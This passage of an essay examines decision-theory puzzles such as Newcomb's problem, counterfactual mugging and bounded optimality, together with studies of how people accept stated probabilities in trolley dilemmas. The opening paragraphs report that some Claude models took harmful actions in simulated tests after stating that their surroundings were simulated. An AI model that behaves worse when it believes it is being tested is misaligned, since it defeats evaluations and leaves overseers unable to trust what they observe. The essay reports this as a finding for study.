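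Newer models also suspect that they are being tested, and they are sometimes right. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, always after stating that their surroundings were simulated. In the transparent-boxes puzzle, this suspicion was a reason to leave the $1,000, but these models used it as a reason to take the harmful actions.

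Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause in training. The bias did not increase during reinforcement learning, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding it. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced the bias on a separate test.

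## What idealised puzzles can show, and the objection from bounded rationality

When a prompt misleads an AI system about where it is, as one misled Claude Mythos 5, the failure is not evidence against Newcomb's problem or the theories tested on it, because nobody wrote the puzzle to predict what a language model would do in a cybersecurity exercise. Decision theorists can say something similar about anti-muggers and lizards, which have little to do with what counterfactual mugging was meant to examine.

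### The case for fixed priors

Their defence of idealised puzzles has three premises:

- A puzzle isolates one feature of a decision theory, such as whether it evaluates acts after updating.
- A theory that gives the wrong answer in the isolated case has a flaw, however rare the case may be.
- If other possible worlds affect the answer, the author should rewrite the puzzle to keep them out.

A participant in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* argued that thought experiments are "tests that examine particular features of decision theories", not measures of how useful a theory is in natural situations. On this view, it hardly matters whether the universal prior favours anti-muggers over muggers, because an author could always change the puzzle.

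*Embedded Agency* describes a test of this kind that works well. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants only money. It knows its own program and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this sentence:

"If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0."

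If a proof of this sentence existed, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of the sentence would then be true, the second because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore guarantee its truth. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

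The choice between two banknotes is a useful puzzle because everyone agrees on the right answer, and only the way the agent reasons about acts it will not perform can explain the mistake. A more realistic prior doesn't necessarily help, since an agent that is only 95% sure it faces this choice can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

There is also a case for studying single decisions first. Demski complains that decision theorists give an agent problems without asking how it got into them. A researcher who disagreed pointed out that people learned a lot about what cats want long before anyone knew about evolution. Similarly, we might understand a single good decision before we understand the learning that leads to it. Demski accepts that single decisions are often easier to analyse, but researchers have studied them much more for that reason, so he expects the easier discoveries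 to be elsewhere.

### Keeping other worlds out

For UDT, David's dilemma is a problem for the premise about rewriting the puzzle. An agent that excludes other worlds because it has met Omega is making the kind of update that UDT forbids, and it could just as well update on the coin.

An author can avoid this problem by giving the agent no earlier history. The agent comes into existence just before the toss, believing only in Omega's game. It has no other worlds to exclude, so the puzzle is a consistent test of the formula E[U | π], and paying is the better policy. But the test now concerns an agent unlike any that had to learn about Omega.

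An example from the same forum thread points to another way out, which is to limit what the agent cares about without changing its beliefs. A chess program that learns to beat a fixed opponent reasons only about chess. The participant who gave this example thought it misleading to say that the program assigns the real world a probability of zero, because its calculations don't represent worlds at all. Similarly, an agent that valued only the money in the two branches of Omega's game would ignore an anti-mugger's prize without having updated on anything.

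This seems to answer the charge of inconsistency, but it describes a much narrower agent than most people have in mind when they ask whether one should pay. The participant conceded that with enough data from the real world, such an agent would start to care about it.

### The comparison with Newtonian gravity

Although Lizard World is his own example, Demski defends theoretical work on simplified problems. He thinks researchers should keep making their assumptions more realistic, and he expects that the essential picture will often survive. Newtonian gravity and general relativity make most of the same predictions in practice. Likewise, Kolmogorov's axioms vindicated much of the earlier work on probability.

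Physicists can also say when Newton's theory is accurate enough, namely when gravity is weak and speeds are far below that of light. A decision puzzle needs a comparable condition. Suppose that the puzzle as written has a weight of m in the agent's probabilities, and that one policy beats another in it by an amount D. All other worlds together have weight 1 − m, and the choice of policy changes the expected outcome in them by at most R. The puzzle's verdict is then certain to survive if

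m × D > (1 − m) × R

For an updateful agent, evidence about its situation raises m towards 1, so the puzzle becomes a better approximation and the comparison with Newton is fair. For a UDT agent, m is the weight that the puzzle had before the agent observed anything, so evidence never improves the approximation. If Omega's game had a prior probability of one in a billion, the $4,950 advantage of paying would be guaranteed to settle the verdict only if R were less than about $0.000005. The verdict might still hold for a larger R, because effects in different worlds can cancel out. If utility has no upper limit, R may have none either, and unbounded utility also makes updateful agents vulnerable to Pascal's mugger.

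A more realistic assumption sometimes reverses a puzzle's conclusion. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium strategy for players with unlimited computing power is to defect. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* cites a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. For instance, a machine with fewer states than there are rounds cannot count to the last round in order to defect there. Each puzzle therefore has to be checked separately to see whether its conclusion holds under more realistic assumptions.

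### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage, the statistician who founded modern Bayesian decision theory, thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world, as Binmore (2017) notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Savage explained the idea with two proverbs, which Binmore (2007) also quotes in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*: "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". Looking before you leap is always feasible in a small world, but not in a large one, where you cannot examine every possibility in advance.

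Savage set this limit because people have to work to make their choices consistent with each other, which is all his axioms require. Binmore's Alice begins with gut feelings. She works out what she would believe after each piece of news she might receive, and revises her feelings until these beliefs no longer conflict. Savage did the same when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to some questions about lotteries were inconsistent, and he changed them. On this account, a prior is the result of these revisions, so if Alice cannot go through all the news she might receive, she has no finished prior for Bayes' rule to update.

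A puzzle's author has already set out the possibilities for the agent. Counterfactual mugging has one coin and one request, so the agent can consider every contingency in a minute. Binmore says that a game counts as a small world almost by definition, and the same seems true of Newcomb's problem and its relatives. His objection therefore applies to concluding that an agent in the open world should follow whichever theory did best in the puzzles, not to the verdicts in the puzzles themselves.

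He compares this step to a mistake about geometry. If Greek geometers had measured the angles of a triangle on the ground, they would have found that they add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, as Euclid's axioms imply. But a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the Earth from each other, has three right angles. The geometers would not have discovered this however many small triangles they measured. Euclid's geometry is an excellent approximation for small triangles, much as Newton's theory is for weak gravity. Both comparisons leave open whether the corresponding approximation in decision theory is accurate for an agent with a broad prior.

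Savage's warning applies especially to UDT, because UDT asks the agent to choose its response to every possible observation before making any of them. It also applies to ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose Alice thinks E is more likely than F, and then learns something that rules out none of the ways either could be true. Under Bayes' rule, she must still consider E more likely. Binmore agrees, if she worked out all the implications beforehand. But if she had given the news little thought because it seemed so unlikely, she would be foolish not to think again now that it has arrived, and she might reasonably change her mind.

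This suggests a distinction that arguments about updating tend to miss, between situations an agent has fully considered and those it has not. The agent in counterfactual mugging had already fully considered the possibility of tails, so seeing tails gives it no reason, on Binmore's argument, to reconsider its policy. An agent that meets Omega after a lifetime without predictors does have such a reason, because it has probably never thought carefully about such an offer. Open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise its prior when a new idea occurs to it. Binmore's argument would extend this to old ideas that the agent had never properly thought through.

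Large worlds may also have no best policy. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer of tin cans with a manufacturer of aircraft. The paper grants that the can maker may safely claim that no other design uses less tin. (A closed cylinder of a given volume uses the least material when its height equals its diameter.) The designer of a flight control system can't make such a claim because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain, and in situations like this an optimal response may not exist.

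### Programs instead of acts

Besides being uncertain about the world, real agents have limited time and reasoning ability. The economist Herbert Simon studied agents that "satisfice", meaning they search only until they find an option that meets a preset aspiration level. In Newcomb's problem, a satisficer content with $1,000 could take both boxes, which guarantee that much, without considering the predictor. One that wanted a good chance of a million would have to consider the predictor's record. So we can't say what a satisficer should choose until we know its aspiration level, which the usual version of the problem doesn't specify.

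Russell and Subramanian look for a stricter standard. A perfectly rational agent always maximises its expected utility, but working out how to do so takes time. An agent might instead aim to eventually find the choice that was best when it began to think. A chess program built on this principle would pick the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Telling the agent to choose the best amount of thinking doesn't solve the problem either, because that choice also takes thought and is often harder than the original one.

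David Thorstad responds to this regress by assessing deliberation and action separately. On his view, it can be rational for an agent to stop thinking early even if the act it settles on is not the rational one. Some defenders of CDT accept a similar compromise, in which it is rational to become a one-boxer but irrational to take one box.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating programs. On a machine M, a bounded-optimal program is the program l that gives the highest value of

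V(l) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

where the sum runs over the environments E that the agent may face, p(E) is the probability of each, and V(l, M, E) is the utility that results when M runs l in E.

One of their examples has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline falls at a random moment within 10 seconds, and an agent with no answer by then gets nothing. The slowest rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second rule finishes in time with probability 0.5 and is worth 0.25, so it is the better of the two to run even though its answer is worth less.

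This standard gives a trivial result for a single known puzzle. If p puts all its weight on Newcomb's problem and the best output is "take one box", then a program that prints those words and does nothing else is bounded-optimal, even though it uses no decision theory. We therefore can't use a one-shot puzzle to determine which general procedure is best for a limited machine.

When a program is judged across many environments, it matters how often the puzzle occurs. Suppose that checking for a predictor costs an agent the equivalent of $1 at every decision. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers receive $979,000 more on average than two-boxers. If a designer counts this difference as the gain from the check, the check is worthwhile only if more than about one decision in 979,000 involves such a predictor. If predictors are rarer than that, a program without the check does better overall,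 even though it takes both boxes whenever it meets one. This is a direct objection to the premise that a failed test reveals a flaw. A special rule such as "take one box if someone describes Newcomb's problem" might avoid most of the $1 cost, and a good program could turn out to be a collection of such rules.

Limits on memory raise a similar issue. Thomas Icard has argued that random choice can be useful to an agent with a finite memory. An agent that chose randomly would do badly against Nozick's predictor, which leaves the large box empty for anyone who randomises. But that would be a poor reason to remove the randomness from an agent that will never meet such a predictor.

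Bounded optimality still needs a stipulated prior, but the probabilities p(E) now belong to the designer instead of the agent. Russell and Subramanian's environments respond only to what the agent does, so they can't include a predictor that reads the agent's program l. One could add such a predictor by letting the environment depend on l as well. Comparing programs by their payoffs would then favour one-boxing whenever the predictor responds to the program, as it does on Demski's design stance.

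### What the bound is a bound on

Idealisers reply, reasonably, that we cannot say a program does as well as its machine allows until we know what doing well means. Soares and Fallenstein look for an idealised decision procedure "suitable for approximation by artificial systems", and argue that the standard versions of CDT and EDT cannot describe one. If a theory chooses badly even with unlimited time and a correct prior, a faster computer will not fix it. The agent with the two banknotes, for example, takes the $5 only if it searches for long enough, so extra computing power makes its choice worse.

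*Embedded Agency* uses idealisation a little differently. It compares Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible version of the game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on and smaller than it. AIXI is a clear theory of agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant treat it as a foil, because its assumptions fail for Emmy, and as an inspiration, because they would like to understand Emmy equally well. An ideal can serve both purposes even if no agent ever approximates it.

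The reply shows that a theory of bounded agents needs a measure of success, and Russell and Subramanian have one. It does not show that the best program for a limited machine will resemble the ideal procedure. Russell and Subramanian suspect that designs which would eventually find the perfect choice are often bad starting points for limited machines, though they call this unproven. Soares and Fallenstein's hope of approximating an ideal depends on the opposite being true, at least for the right ideal.

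Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard that helps make this disagreement precise. In its worst-case form, a program meets the standard if there is some fixed k such that, on a machine k times faster, it would do at least as well as any rival does on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. A program that compared UDT's policies one by one would probably fail, since each further possible observation doubles the number of policies and no fixed k could offset that growth. UDT could still be the right standard for judging faster programs. Its verdicts on the puzzles would then matter, but they would describe UDT as a standard rather than how a good program works.

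### Whether readers accept the stated probabilities

Calculation alone can show what a theory recommends in a puzzle, but judging the recommendation wrong usually requires an intuition about the case, and that intuition is useful only if it responds to the case as written. Psychologists have tested whether intuitions do this using trolley dilemmas, in which killing one person saves five. In the "switch" version, the agent diverts a runaway train onto a track with one worker on it. In the "footbridge" version, the agent pushes someone off a bridge to stop the train. Most people find the second much harder to accept, and philosophers often attribute this to a moral difference between the two acts.

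People may also disbelieve the story. In two experiments, Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, found that participants' estimates of how probable the outcomes were differed between two dilemmas modelled on these cases, and were associated with their choices. Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, found a similar pattern across seven studies with 968 participants in total. Even when told explicitly that an act would have a particular outcome, participants substituted their own estimates of its probability, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements.

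*Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed figures. Its 84 participants read 18 dilemmas, each with one life against five, and judged which option was morally better. For each dilemma, they also estimated the probability of four outcomes: the five surviving and the one dying if the agent killed, and the five dying and the one surviving if the agent did not. Although the stories said that these outcomes "will" happen, participants rated the survival of the five after a killing as 100% certain in only 14% of cases, and the death of the one in 38%.

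Their estimates also predicted their choices. The odds of choosing to kill were about twice as high when the estimated chance that killing would save the five was one standard deviation higher. They were about 2.5 times as high when the estimated chance that the five would otherwise die was one standard deviation higher. The general type of dilemma still made a difference after the researchers controlled for all four estimates, so doubts about the outcomes only partly explained the choices.

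In a second study, 272 people read eight of the dilemmas. For about half of them the outcomes "will" happen, and for the others they had a "100% chance" of happening. The two classic cases came out as follows:

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate that killing saves the five (first study) | 83.6% | 68.5% |
| Chose to kill (first study) | 55% | 24% |
| Chose to kill when outcomes "will" happen (second study) | 78.3% | 35.5% |
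| Chose to kill when outcomes have a "100% chance" (second study) | 82.1% | 43.3% |

Stating the certainty as a number made people more willing to kill in all seven dilemmas for which Shou and colleagues report figures, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned the wording, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations in the first study. But the gap between the switch and footbridge dilemmas shrank only from 43 points to 39. The researchers did not ask participants in the second study whether they believed the 100% figure. If participants did believe it, most of the contrast that interests philosophers has nothing to do with doubts about the outcome.

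Moral judgements may also affect probability estimates. *What's Wrong Is Wrisky* (Relihan, Thomas and Ditto, 2019) reports four studies in which people tended to see acts they considered morally wrong as risky. Shou and colleagues tried to rule out one version of this, in which people adjust their estimates to justify a choice they have just made. They repeated four dilemmas with an extra option that was clearly better than killing or doing nothing, so that participants had no need to justify either. The estimates did not change significantly. This does not rule out the effect Relihan and colleagues describe, because someone who thinks pushing a man off a bridge is wrong would still think so when a better option is available.

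People do not ignore stated probabilities either. *Trolley Problems Reimagined* (Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues) asked participants whether someone should fire a rocket to destroy a missile that would otherwise kill five people. The rocket might be certain to kill one bystander or have a 1% chance of killing 100. Participants treated such combinations alike when the expected number of deaths was the same, and their confidence depended on the ratio of expected lives saved to expected lives lost. *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also studied sensitivity to ratio and probability. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since a person can respond to differences between stated probabilities while doubting all of them somewhat.

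The experiments concern moral dilemmas, and they may not carry over to puzzles about money. Still, counterfactual mugging looks particularly vulnerable. Suppose a reader gives probability t to Omega's being a genuine predictor that would have paid on heads, and assumes that a fraud would also ask for $100 on tails. A policy of paying is then worth

0.5 × t × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100

which is positive only if t is above 1%. Most people would give a stranger with this story a much lower probability than that. Someone who feels sure that one should refuse may therefore be reacting to an ordinary fraud, in which case UDT would agree with them. Newcomb's problem is less fragile under EDT, because the standard payoffs make one-boxing better even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than chance.

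### Refuting, designing and predicting

How much this matters depends on the puzzle's purpose. One clear counterexample, however improbable, is enough to refute a theory that claims to give the right answer in every possible decision, provided the description is consistent and there are good grounds for calling the theory's answer wrong. The choice between $5 and $10 easily meets both conditions. Counterfactual mugging meets them less easily, since people disagree about the answer and some of them may be answering a different question. A theorist can also avoid refutation by claiming less, as Savage did by restricting his theory to small worlds, but this leaves most real-life decisions without a theory.

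Besides whether an agent passes the test, its designer needs to know which situations the agent will meet, how often, what is at stake in each, and what the agent can compute in time. A puzzle can reveal a type of failure, such as spending $1,000 worth of effort to avoid bad news. Whether the failure is worth preventing depends on the probabilities p(E), which the puzzle does not supply. A very rare situation may still deserve attention if a mistake in it would be disastrous. Designers can also use puzzles as Savage used Allais's questions, to find conflicts among their own judgements before they build those judgements into a machine.

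The stipulated prior is the least useful part of the puzzle for predicting what an agent will do, because the agent acts on its own probabilities. Binmore describes a gambler at a roulette table who feels lucky and bets accordingly. Her bets can satisfy all of Savage's axioms even though her probabilities differ from the true frequencies, which she may even know. An observer who knew only that she maximised expected utility and that the wheel was fair would predict her bets wrongly. Similarly, when a language model reads that a predictor is 99% accurate, its answer depends on whether it accepts the figure, takes it to apply to itself, and uses the result of its own calculation. Grok did not use its result when the large prize was only $1,001.
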